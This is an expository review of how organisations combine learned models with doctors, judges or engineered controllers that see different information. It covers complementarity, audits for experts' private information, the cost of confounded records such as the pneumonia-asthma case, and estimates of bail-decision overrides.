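# Adding a learned model to an expert or engineered system that sees different information

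## What it means to improve a system that sees different things

Most organisations that make serious decisions already have a person or system that makes them, such as a doctor in a hospital, a judge in a court, or a control program written by an engineer in a chemical plant. Many now want to improve these decisions by adding a model that has learned from data. The model and the existing decision-maker often work from different information, so the one that does worse on average may still have information that the other lacks. If both had the same information, the choice would be fairly simple, because the organisation could measure both and keep the better one.

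Here, the *incumbent* is the existing decision-maker, called an *expert* if it is a person and a *controller* if it is an engineered system, whether a hand-written program or a closed model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The *learned model* is the component that an organisation trains on data and adds to the incumbent. *Recorded information* is the learned model's input. *Private information* is what one side can use and the other cannot see, and either side may have some.

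The usual example is a doctor who sees the patient and a model that reads the chart. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if not. The radiologist can read about the cough in the clinical history, while the model in the paper's experiment received only the X-ray.

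The information that only one party has can also be a goal. In a drone experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), the pilot knew which object the camera should face after landing, while the software copilot knew only the position of the landing pad. In a factory, the model often has the extra information. *SAFE-OCC* (2022) describes plants whose automatic control loop runs on ordinary sensors while an operator watches a camera for things those sensors cannot measure, such as visible emissions from a flare. A neural network can read the camera image and supply the missing measurement to the loop, but it may supply a wrong value when the image is unlike anything in its training data.

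### Complementarity

*Complementarity* means that the combination does better than either side would alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, write this as a condition on average losses, where a lower loss is better:

L(team) < min( L(expert), L(model) )

So a doctor with a model has to do better than both the doctor alone and the model alone. In their illustration of 25 cases, the model gets 13 wrong and the human 15, but they are both wrong on only 5. Somebody who could always pick the right one of the two answers would make 5 errors instead of the model's 13. Some of those 5 might also be avoided, because two people, or a person and a program, can sometimes pool their information and reach an answer that neither had proposed.

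Whether a human and a model do better together than alone depends on which cases each gets wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the model's errors correlate negatively with the human's, the decision-maker can construct strategies guaranteed to improve expected utility. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reaches a related result by sorting cases according to who was right. It follows from the paper's definitions that a team beats the model exactly when it corrects more of the model's wrong answers than it spoils right ones, and the same condition applies to beating the human. A human can correct the model, for example, in what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases, where a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week as he always does, but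 an observer knows that he has just broken his leg.

The definition has some weaknesses as a standard of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that nobody can check whether it has been met until the outcomes are known, so it gives no guidance on the case at hand. It is also relative, so a poor expert and a poor model can satisfy it by doing slightly better together. An overall gain can hide a loss for some group of patients. Complementarity also appears in experiments less often than the idea suggests.

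### Information and skill

Two decision-makers can err on different cases because they received different facts or because they used the same facts differently. More training data may improve how a system uses the facts it receives, but it cannot make up for missing ones, because any fixed rule that reads only the patient record, however well trained, will give the same answer for two patients with identical records.

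Hemmer and colleagues ran one experiment on each. In the first, people estimated house prices with the help of a model that received the street, city, size and number of rooms. All participants also had those facts, and half saw a photograph of the house. Without the photograph, people working with the model missed the price by $160,095 on average, which was not significantly better than the model's own $163,080. With the photograph, they missed by $148,009, a clear improvement. People who had the photograph but no model missed by $200,510, so they were much less accurate than the model but could still help improve its estimates.

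In the second experiment, the humans and the model named what was in the same distorted pictures, so they could differ only in skill. The experimenters prepared two models that each erred on about 27% of the pictures, and trained one of them to do well where people tend to fail. People working with the ordinary model erred on 24.7% of pictures, while people working with the other model erred on 14.6%. Both experiments show complementarity by the definition above, but only the first is evidence about a system that sees different things. Many studies that report complementarity are like the second.

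Sometimes it is hard to tell whether an improvement came from the new information or from the training. In *OmniTacTune*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left camera-based robot controllers unchanged and added a learned correction that also used a touch sensor. Success rates on four tasks, such as inserting a plug, rose from 5–40% to 85–100%, but the robot had also practised for 40 to 80 minutes. A rival method that learned a correction from the camera alone averaged 37.5% after training, against 93.75% with touch. This suggests that practice was not the main cause of the improvement, though the two methods differ in more than the sensor.

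Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put the distinction into a formula. The value of a signal, v, is the reduction in loss that somebody would get from the best possible use of it. If H is what the human knows and A is the model's output, then the model adds

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

and the benefit that actually appears is this amount minus a penalty for using the two signals badly. When the penalty is the larger, adding the model does harm. The quantity v(A | H) can be very far from v(A), the model's value when it stands alone. An accurate model that repeats what the doctor has already worked out adds almost nothing. The opposite can happen with a rare disease where treatment requires near certainty: neither the doctor's evidence nor the model's is enough to justify treating, and the two together are. What drives the difference is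 *information overlap*, the share of the model's evidence that the expert already has. In a crowdsourced experiment, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people gained more from a model that carried more information beyond their own.

### A clinic with two kinds of patient

In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have chart profile A and half have profile B. Half of the profile A patients show a sign that the doctor can see at the bedside but nobody writes down. The doctor also reads the charts, which are the model's only information. The patients' chances of survival are as follows.

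| Patients | Share of all | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A, sign present | 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Profile A, sign absent | 25% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Profile B | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In profile A, the right policy is to treat only the patients with the sign, which would give a survival rate of 0.85. The doctor makes the right choice 80% of the time, whether or not the sign is there, and gets 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.79. The model cannot distinguish the two groups, so it gets 0.70 whether it treats everyone (the average of 0.8 and 0.6), no one (the average of 0.5 and 0.9), or any mixture. In profile B, treatment always helps, but the doctor has never noticed this and treats half of the patients at random, which gives 0.70. The model treats them all and gets 0.80.

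| Who decides | Profile A | Profile B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.745 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Doctor for A, model for B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.795 |
| Best possible choice every time | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

The doctor does better in profile A because of information the model lacks, while the model does better in profile B only because it makes better use of a chart the doctor also has. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the overlap in profile B is complete and v(A | H) is zero, so a doctor who used all the available information perfectly would not need the model. The model is still worth having because real doctors don't use that information perfectly.

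### Why average accuracy cannot settle who decides

A manager who compared only the two totals, 0.75 and 0.745, would replace the doctor. That mistake would lose 45 lives in every thousand, the difference between 0.795 and 0.75. An average doesn't show which cases one side handles far better and which it handles far worse. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues (2025) that a rule for combining two judges using only their overall accuracy cannot, in general, do better than the better judge.

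*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) made the point early with photographs of the retina, which doctors and an algorithm examined for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of cases and the algorithm on 4%. Giving some cases to the algorithm and the rest to doctors lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, which was better than full automation. The algorithm made no errors on some 40% of the cases, but erred far more often than its average on a small share of the others. The doctors and the algorithm had the same photographs, so they differed in skill rather than information. Part of the gain came from having several doctors read each case given to them.

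In the radiology experiment, the experts and the model also had different information. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without the clinical history, which the model lacked, and compared their answers with the verdict of a panel of five specialists. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but the history still brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdict. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of sick above healthy, the model scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its output with the radiologists' own estimates scored 0.88. That modest gain would shrink if the hospital gave the model the history too.

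### Calibration and confounding

Two statistical ideas come up at almost every step. The first is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out positive. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated model may not help with a decision. For example, a model that gave every treated profile A patient a 70% chance of survival would be calibrated if the clinic treated them all and 70% survived, but it wouldn't help the clinic decide which of them to treat.

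The second is *hidden confounding*, in which something unrecorded influenced both the past decision and its outcome, so the records are misleading about what the decision caused. The clinic's files would have this problem. Because the doctor mostly treats the profile A patients who have the sign, four in five of the treated have it, compared with one in five of the untreated. The files show survival of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 among the treated and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 among the untreated. A model trained on them would predict that treatment harms profile A patients and that withholding it from all of them would save 82%, when it would save 70%. The 82% prediction is calibrated on the old records but stops being calibrated once the clinic acts on it. In profile B, where the doctor chooses at random, the survival rates in the files reflect the treatment's actual effect.

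A related problem, called *selective labels*, is that outcomes are known only for cases where the past decision allowed them to be observed. For example, when a radiologist sees nothing suspicious and orders no further test, nobody learns whether the radiologist missed something.

### Ways of putting the two together

An organisation can connect a learned model to an incumbent in six main ways.

1. It can replace the incumbent. The model decides every case, and whatever the incumbent alone could see goes unused.
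2. It can use the incumbent's view as an input. The expert notes an *intended action*, meaning what they would do if nobody intervened, and the model treats this as one more piece of data. The bedside sign then reaches the model second-hand, through the choice that it influenced.
3. It can correct the incumbent's output. The controller stays as it is and the model adds a learned adjustment, a *residual correction*, as in the robots with touch. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists some close relatives, such as having the model tune the controller's parameters or set the targets that it tracks.
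4. It can share control, so that person and software steer the same machine at the same time.
5. It can divide the cases. A *deferral* rule sends each one to the model or to the expert, which is how the clinic gets to 0.795.
6. It can advise. The expert sees the model's output and makes the final decision, which keeps all the private information in play but leaves the weighing to a person, who may follow the model when their own view was right (*over-trust*) or ignore it when the model was right (*under-trust*).

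In several of these arrangements, one side can *override* the other, meaning that its choice replaces the other's in a particular case. Which arrangement works best depends partly on how much information the two sides share. In simulations, *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) found that as the human and model shared more of their inputs, the gain from dividing the cases between them grew, while the gain from merging their judgments on the same case shrank.

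Before choosing an arrangement, an organisation has to find out what each side knows. Asking the experts is not enough, because they often have no clear idea of what the model receives, as *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes. The organisation then has to learn what it can from records that hidden knowledge has shaped. After that, it can choose how to combine the two, guard against over-trust if a person makes the final decision, and test the combined system before and during use.

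## Testing whether the expert knows something the model does not

Before an organisation automates a decision, or combines an expert with a model, it can audit the expert's past judgments to see whether they contain information that the model could not have worked out from its inputs. The expert's accuracy is a poor guide to this. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus random noise. An algorithm is given only X and predicts the outcome as well as X allows. An expert sees both quantities but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The expert may be much less accurate than the algorithm, but the expert's forecasts carry information about U that no algorithm using only X can supply.

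Their audit starts from the idea that if a doctor can predict better than chance which of two patients with identical records will become seriously ill, the doctor must be using information that isn't in the records.

### Swapping the answers for identical records

Alur and colleagues turn this intuition into a statistical test. The hypothesis that the auditor tries to reject is that, among cases with the same record X, the expert's forecast Ŷ has no connection with the outcome Y. In symbols:

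Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The procedure is short.

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as nearly identical as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's actual forecasts.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two forecasts and leave the records and outcomes where they are. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled forecasts had fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random. If this happened in fewer than, say, 5% of the repetitions, reject the hypothesis.

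If the expert knew nothing beyond the record, the swapped forecasts would be just as likely as the real ones, so the real ones would have no tendency to rank near the top. The auditor doesn't need a theory of how the expert thinks. Nor does the auditor need to choose an algorithm for comparison, because a rejection applies to every algorithm that reads only X. An organisation that has a particular model in mind can instead pair cases by that model's output to find out whether the expert adds anything to it.

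Alur and colleagues mainly applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. Many hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision, a points system from 2000 based on nine characteristics, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The doctors could also examine and question the patient, so they might learn things not included in the score, such as that the patient was taking blood thinners. Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

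| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Adverse outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all adverse outcomes | Other patients correctly sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On these figures, admitting everyone with a score above 1, as the guidelines suggest, catches almost as many of the serious cases as the doctors did and sends more of the others home, so a manager might well let the score decide. The audit nevertheless gave strong evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the nine values. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with exactly the same nine values, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. In the other 956 pairs, a swap made no difference because the two patients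 had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine values, the 44 pairs where a swap changed the number of errors should have split about evenly, and the probability of a split this lopsided would have been below one in a thousand.

This is good evidence that the doctors used something outside the score, but nine values are far fewer than a hospital's records contain, and a model that read the whole chart might recover part of what the doctors knew. Admission may also have caused some of the outcomes it appeared to predict, since admitted patients have more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure. Alur and colleagues argue that this kind of problem is smaller here because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure and the records show which discharged patients came back.

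### Groups that look the same to every model

The swap test needs closely matched pairs. If the two records in a pair differ, the expert may have responded to that difference, and the test can then falsely indicate private information. The extra risk of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of pairs and ε is the largest amount by which the true chance of a swap in any pair differs from one half. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.001, this bound is almost 10 percentage points. An auditor needs another approach for X-rays, because no two images are alike.

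Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical records with records that no available model can usefully tell apart. The auditor first chooses a class of models, F, which might be a handful of commercial products or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group of cases S is *α-indistinguishable* if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

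Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so the condition means that within the group, every model's output is at most slightly related to the outcome. A *multicalibrated partition* divides all the cases into such groups. The models may be very good at identifying which group a patient belongs to, but they add almost no information about the patient's outcome within that group.

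When there are only a few models, the auditor can find such groups by clustering cases to which the models give similar outputs. For a very large class of models, the auditor can train a predictor in rounds until no model in the class improves on it much among cases with the same score, then group the cases by score.

Within each group, the auditor fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion alone. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that, for every group k and every model f in the class,

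E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

with all averages taken inside the group, and with γ and β as the intercept and slope of the fitted line. The line therefore has a lower squared error than any of the models by at least four times the squared covariance, less an allowance of 2α for groups that are only approximately indistinguishable.

The proof starts from the fact that no model's predictions have much relationship with the outcome inside the group, so no model can do much better than always predicting the group's average. The fitted line improves on that average by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). An opinion between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the improvement is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)². If the expert's opinion is unrelated to the outcome, the line's slope is zero and the opinion doesn't affect the prediction.

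Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and an expert says "yes" for half the group and is right 75% of the time. In 37.5% of cases the expert says "yes" and the patient has the disease, so the covariance is 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Without the expert, the best prediction is 50% for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. The fitted line gives 75% after a "yes" and 25% after a "no", and its squared error is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. The improvement of 0.0625 equals 4 × 0.125². If α were 0.01, the guarantee would fall to 0.0425.

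Treating the expert's answers as certain, at 100% or 0%, would have given a squared error of 0.25, no better than ignoring the expert. The benefit came from learning how much weight to give the answers.

A related theorem provides a test for models that answer only yes or no. If some model in the class could explain everything the expert's opinion reveals about the outcome, the covariance between the opinion and the outcome inside a group could not exceed √(α/2). With α at 0.01, the limit is about 0.07, so a covariance of 0.125 would show that the expert was contributing something no model in the class could capture.

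### X-rays and escape rooms

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the method on eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition for reading chest X-rays. The test set had 500 images, and the condition was atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth and three other radiologists as the experts. Over all the images, these three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms.

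The difference appeared in one group of 148 patients (29.6% of the total) for whom every algorithm gave a positive answer. The algorithms were right about every sick patient in the group and wrong about every healthy one. The three radiologists cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy patients, but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the sick ones. All three radiologists' answers had a higher correlation with the truth than any algorithm's, because the algorithms' answers did not vary within the group and so had no correlation with the truth.

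Even so, the radiologists made about as many mistakes as the algorithms, or more. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right for 106 patients, the first radiologist for 107 and the second for 97. The radiologists' answers were valuable mainly in combination with the other information. Using the first radiologist's opinion in the fitted line would lower the squared error in this group from about 0.203 to 0.187.

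The study also cannot show that the radiologists had private information, because they saw only the image, which the algorithms had too. The radiologists may have read it more skilfully. They may also have been better at predicting what their colleagues would say, since other radiologists' readings were treated as the correct answers. For two of the other four conditions in the data, at least two of the radiologists again did better than the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. For the other two, the sample was too small to tell.

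In their other experiment, people did see more than the model. Participants looked at a photograph of a group that had just attempted an escape room, a game of solving puzzles to get out, and guessed whether the group had succeeded. The model received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling. It was right 72.2% of the time on new photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best of four sets of participants. The model's scores divided the photographs into three bins, and within each bin the guesses of all four sets of participants still correlated with the outcome. People had therefore used information that no decision tree of up to five levels could extract from the 33 features. This is closer to the situation of a doctor at the bedside. However, a more complex model might have extracted more from the same features, and the participants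 might have added less to a model that saw the photograph.

### Information that would change the decision

An expert can pass these audits and still be of no use in making a decision. In the worked case, the expert moved the probability of disease from 50% to either 75% or 25%. If treatment is justified whenever the probability exceeds 50%, the expert's opinion determines who should be treated. But if treatment is so dangerous that it is justified only above about 83%, nobody should be treated, whatever the expert says. If it is so safe that it is justified above about 17%, everybody should be. The expert's opinion reduces the squared error by a quarter in all three cases, but it changes who should be treated only in the first.

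Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call the missing quantity *boundary regret*. Let b be the probability after hearing the expert, and let V(b) be the expected reward of the best action at that probability. Then

boundary regret = V(b) − (expected reward at b of the action the model alone would have chosen)

The value of consulting the expert provably equals the average boundary regret, which is zero unless some opinion the expert might give would make a different action better.

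One test used chest X-rays that a neural network and five radiologists had all read for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. On average, the readers' opinions improved the network's predictions considerably. When false alarms and missed cases were weighted equally, in all 25 combinations a reader's opinion tended to be worth more to the decision in cases where it added more information. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed case, the readers' opinions had no estimated value for the decision in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even in the tenth of cases where reader and network disagreed most, the reader's opinion would have left the decision unchanged 97.4% of the time.

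This matters most when experts have time for only some of the cases. With equal costs and enough time to review a fifth of the images, choosing those where the reader was likely to change the decision raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. Choosing those where the reader was likely to add the most information raised it by 9.2, not much more than the 7.6 from choosing at random. Simply choosing the images nearest the decision threshold raised it by 14.4, so an organisation without the data to predict its readers' opinions can still get most of the benefit.

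### What the model adds to the expert

An organisation with a good expert should also test whether the model knows something the expert does not. The model's marginal value, v(A | H), is what its signal A adds for somebody who already has the expert's information H. A buyer who compares models on a benchmark is comparing v(A), which may rank them differently from v(A | H). In the mathematical treatment by Amin and colleagues, there are many small independent clues, and the expert and the model each report the average of the clues they have.

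Suppose a doctor has 10 clues. One model has 4 clues, all new to the doctor, and another has 8, of which the doctor already has 6. If the starting estimate and each clue have a variance of 1, the 8-clue model is more accurate by itself. It lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.11, while the 4-clue model lowers it to 0.20. But the 4-clue model helps the doctor more. It lowers the doctor's error from 0.091 to 0.067, while the 8-clue model lowers it only to 0.084, less than a third of the improvement. It adds less partly because only two of its clues are new and partly because its output combines them with six the doctor already has.

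A more accurate model helps a doctor who uses the signals perfectly, as long as its overlap with what the doctor already sees stays the same. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap often will stay the same from one generation of models to the next, if the new model draws on the same kinds of source. But if a developer improves a model by giving it more of what the doctor already sees, the overlap grows and the added accuracy may not help. A doctor who counts the shared evidence twice may even do worse than before.

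Amin and colleagues use the rare disease mentioned earlier to show how large the marginal value can be when there is no overlap. The disease affects one person in a thousand, and the doctor and the model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%.

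### Past decisions as a stand-in for knowledge

Calculating v(A | H) requires H, and nobody can write down everything that a doctor knows. The usual solution is to use the doctor's decisions instead, on the assumption that any information a person uses will eventually show up in what they decide. The measure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* works this way. If R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker with given information, D the expert's past decisions and V some further signal, such as a model's prediction, then the *agent-complementary information value* of V is

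ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D)

To estimate how much the signal V adds to the expert's decisions D, an analyst trains one predictor on D alone and another on both, picks the best action under each, and compares the payoffs on cases not used to train either predictor. Repeating the comparison with the first predictor trained on V alone gives the value that the expert adds to the model.

The same paper tests whether the measure can help in choosing a model. In its experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. They saw six features of each house, two of them labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Both missed the true price by a little over 14% on average. By the measure, the six-feature model had more than twice as much to add (4.61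 percentage points against 2.00). It reduced people's errors by 6.24 points and the other model by 5.96, so the measure ranked the models correctly, but people made little use of the extra information. The gap widened to 6.94 against 5.31 when the display highlighted the features that gave the model its extra information.

People missed even more information in a study of fake videos that the paper reanalysed. An AI detector's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about which videos were fake, while the judgments of people working alone contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the detector's predictions still contained only about 30%. In hospital data on chest X-rays, radiologists' written reports and each of five image models contained information that the other lacked. This result is more convincing because the correct answers came from blood tests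 rather than from other radiologists' votes.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use past human decisions to check whether the model's inputs are sufficient. If an ideal decision-maker would do better with both the inputs and the human decisions than with the inputs alone, people are contributing something the inputs lack, and any estimate of the best achievable performance has to include it. An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), separates the value of this contribution from the value of recorded signals that people fail to use. Both values are calculated for an ideal decision-maker, so they show a possible gain that a real team may not achieve.

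Experts may use much less information in their decisions than they have. In the clinic, the doctor reads the same charts as the model, so the marginal value of the model given the doctor's knowledge is zero. But an ideal decision-maker who knew only which treatment the doctor intended for each patient would treat everyone, for a survival rate of 0.75. With the charts as well, the decision-maker could follow the doctor in profile A and treat everyone in profile B, for a rate of 0.795. Given only the doctor's decisions, then, the charts add 0.045, or 45 lives per thousand patients. This figure is more useful than the zero to an organisation that has to work with its current doctor. Because the doctor already has the charts, though, training the doctor might do as much good as buying a model.

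### Limits of the audit

When an expert passes the test, the organisation learns that the expert's decisions reflect something the model lacks, but not what it is. The emergency-room doctors may have been responding to blood thinners, to a patient's colour or to something a relative said. If the hospital could identify the source, it might record it and give it to the model, and the next audit might have a different result. Experts may also pass without any insight into individual cases. If one of several hospitals had sicker patients and a policy of admitting more of them, the doctors' decisions would match the outcomes better than chance, even if none of the doctors could tell one patient from another.

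An expert may fail the audit because there are too few cases on file. When Alur and colleagues used only the 100 closest pairs of patients, just 6 pairs counted toward the result. They split 5 to 1, giving a p-value of 0.061, which missed the usual 5% standard. The same doctors passed by a wide margin with 1,000 pairs. Audits are especially weak when experts nearly always make the same decision, because few pairs then contain two different decisions. These doctors admitted 86% of patients. An expert may also fail because the audit scores the wrong thing, for example if a judge cares about fairness as well as the recorded outcome.

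The most serious restriction is that both methods from Alur's group assume the expert's judgment does not affect the outcome. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, since diagnosing a collapsed lung does not change the lung's condition, but not for a treatment. In profile B of the clinic, the doctor treats patients at random, so the treatment choices reveal no knowledge of the patients. Yet 80% of treated patients survive, compared with 60% of untreated patients, so an auditor who took each treatment as a forecast of survival would credit the doctor with expertise. In profile A, the doctor does see something that the chart leaves out, but treated patients survive slightly less often than untreated patients, so the same auditor would conclude that the doctor knows nothing.

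## Estimating from past records what an override would do

Because treatment changes what happens to the patient, a clinic deciding whether a model should override its doctor has to estimate what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently. The clinic's records show only what followed the doctor's actual choice. If the doctor had chosen at random among patients with the same chart, the clinic could compare the treated patients with the untreated ones, but a doctor who has information that isn't in the chart does not choose at random.

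In profile A of the clinic, a model that chose treatments by comparing the survival rates in the files would treat nobody. Its predicted survival rate would be 0.82, but the actual rate would be 0.70, below the doctor's 0.79. The true average effect of treatment in this profile is zero, but the files show a difference of 0.76 − 0.82 = −0.06 between treated and untreated patients, because the doctor's choices of whom to treat raised the two survival rates by different amounts.

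More records of the same kind would make the −0.06 more precise but would not remove its bias, and neither would a better estimation method. *Should They Shoot?* (2026) notes that the standard tools for estimating treatment effects, from causal forests to specialised neural networks, all learn the true effect plus the same bias and cannot correct a wrong sign. The bias can run in either direction. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that a drug looks worse than it is if doctors prescribe it to sicker patients, and looks good for everybody if they prescribe it only to the patients it helps most.

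### Asthma as a false sign of safety

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, these patients would have lost the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

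This case differs a little from the clinic's because asthma was in the records. The model had no information about the care that followed, so it estimated the risk under the hospitals' usual practice. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because they had received the same care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they scored 0.86, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, while logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, they could not see what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually prompt care, a network might have recommended sending them home.

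Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each variable and for a few pairs of variables, so a doctor can look at each curve and redraw it. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to be protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

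Redrawing a curve works only if somebody recognises that the pattern is medically wrong. They must also judge how large the correction should be, because hospitals that rarely send asthmatic patients home have little data on how dangerous that would be. Caruana (2022) thinks a health insurer should keep the original model, since it wants to predict deaths under existing care, but that the model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

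### Lenient and strict judges

In the clinic, every patient has a recorded outcome, but only under one of the two choices. With selective labels, one of the choices produces no outcome to record. For example, if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to estimate from past records what an override would do. It used about 750,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model received the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. Judges had that information and also saw the defendant and heard the lawyers. The researchers trained the model on released defendants and simulated what would happen if it decided whom to detain. In the simulation, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without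 detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

These figures depend on a guess, based on released defendants with similar records, about how detained defendants would have behaved. If judges detained people for good reasons that the records omit, the guess is too optimistic. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that did not need this guess. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the two judges see similar defendants. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, treats the 10 with the highest risk predicted by the model as detained, and compares the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so the analyst knows how all of them behaved. The model again did better than the strict judges.

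This is stronger evidence, but only about a lenient judge followed by a model. The lenient judge has already detained 10 defendants using whatever was visible in the courtroom, which improves the model's results. The comparison also cannot show what would happen if the model released someone whom even lenient judges detain.

Another objection is that judges may value things the data omit. A judge might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or might hesitate to detain a young defendant. Such decisions would look like errors when compared with a model that ranks people only by their chance of missing a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their simulation with other outcomes, including violent crime, and still found gains. But Rambachan (2021) argues in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that their approach, which pools all the judges, still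 assumes that a judge's priorities do not vary with the defendant's characteristics, that all judges share the same priorities, and that they all have the same private information.

### Mistakes that no private information could excuse

Rambachan's own test drops these assumptions. It looks for decisions that would be mistaken whatever the judge had seen in court.

Suppose a judge releases defendants whose risk of failing to appear seems to be below some threshold and detains those whose risk seems to be above it. The judge may use any private information, as long as the resulting beliefs are accurate on average. Then in every group of defendants, those released must fail to appear at a rate no higher than the threshold, and those detained must have a failure rate no lower than it. This gives a condition that an analyst can check:

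highest failure rate among released defendants in any group ≤ lowest possible ceiling on the failure rate among detained defendants in any group

For example, suppose that 40% of the people a judge releases from a high-risk group fail to appear, while at most 25% of the people the same judge detains from a low-risk group would have failed to appear if released. The judge can't be applying the same risk threshold to both groups, and would have done better to detain more of the high-risk group and fewer of the low-risk group.

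An analyst can use lenient judges' records to set a ceiling on the failure-to-appear rate among the people a stricter judge detains, by first finding a range for the whole group. If lenient judges release 90% of a group, and the defendants who are released and fail to appear make up 10% of the group, then between 10% and 20% of the whole group would fail to appear if released. The rate is uncertain only because no one knows what the 10% whom even lenient judges detain would have done.

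The test also needs an assumption about which characteristics may affect the judge's priorities, as opposed to the judge's estimate of risk. If every characteristic may affect the priorities, a different threshold for each kind of defendant can explain almost any pattern of decisions. Without a ceiling on the missing outcomes, perfect private information can explain any pattern too. The test can therefore find mistakes only if the analyst limits both the characteristics that may affect priorities and the values the missing outcomes may take.

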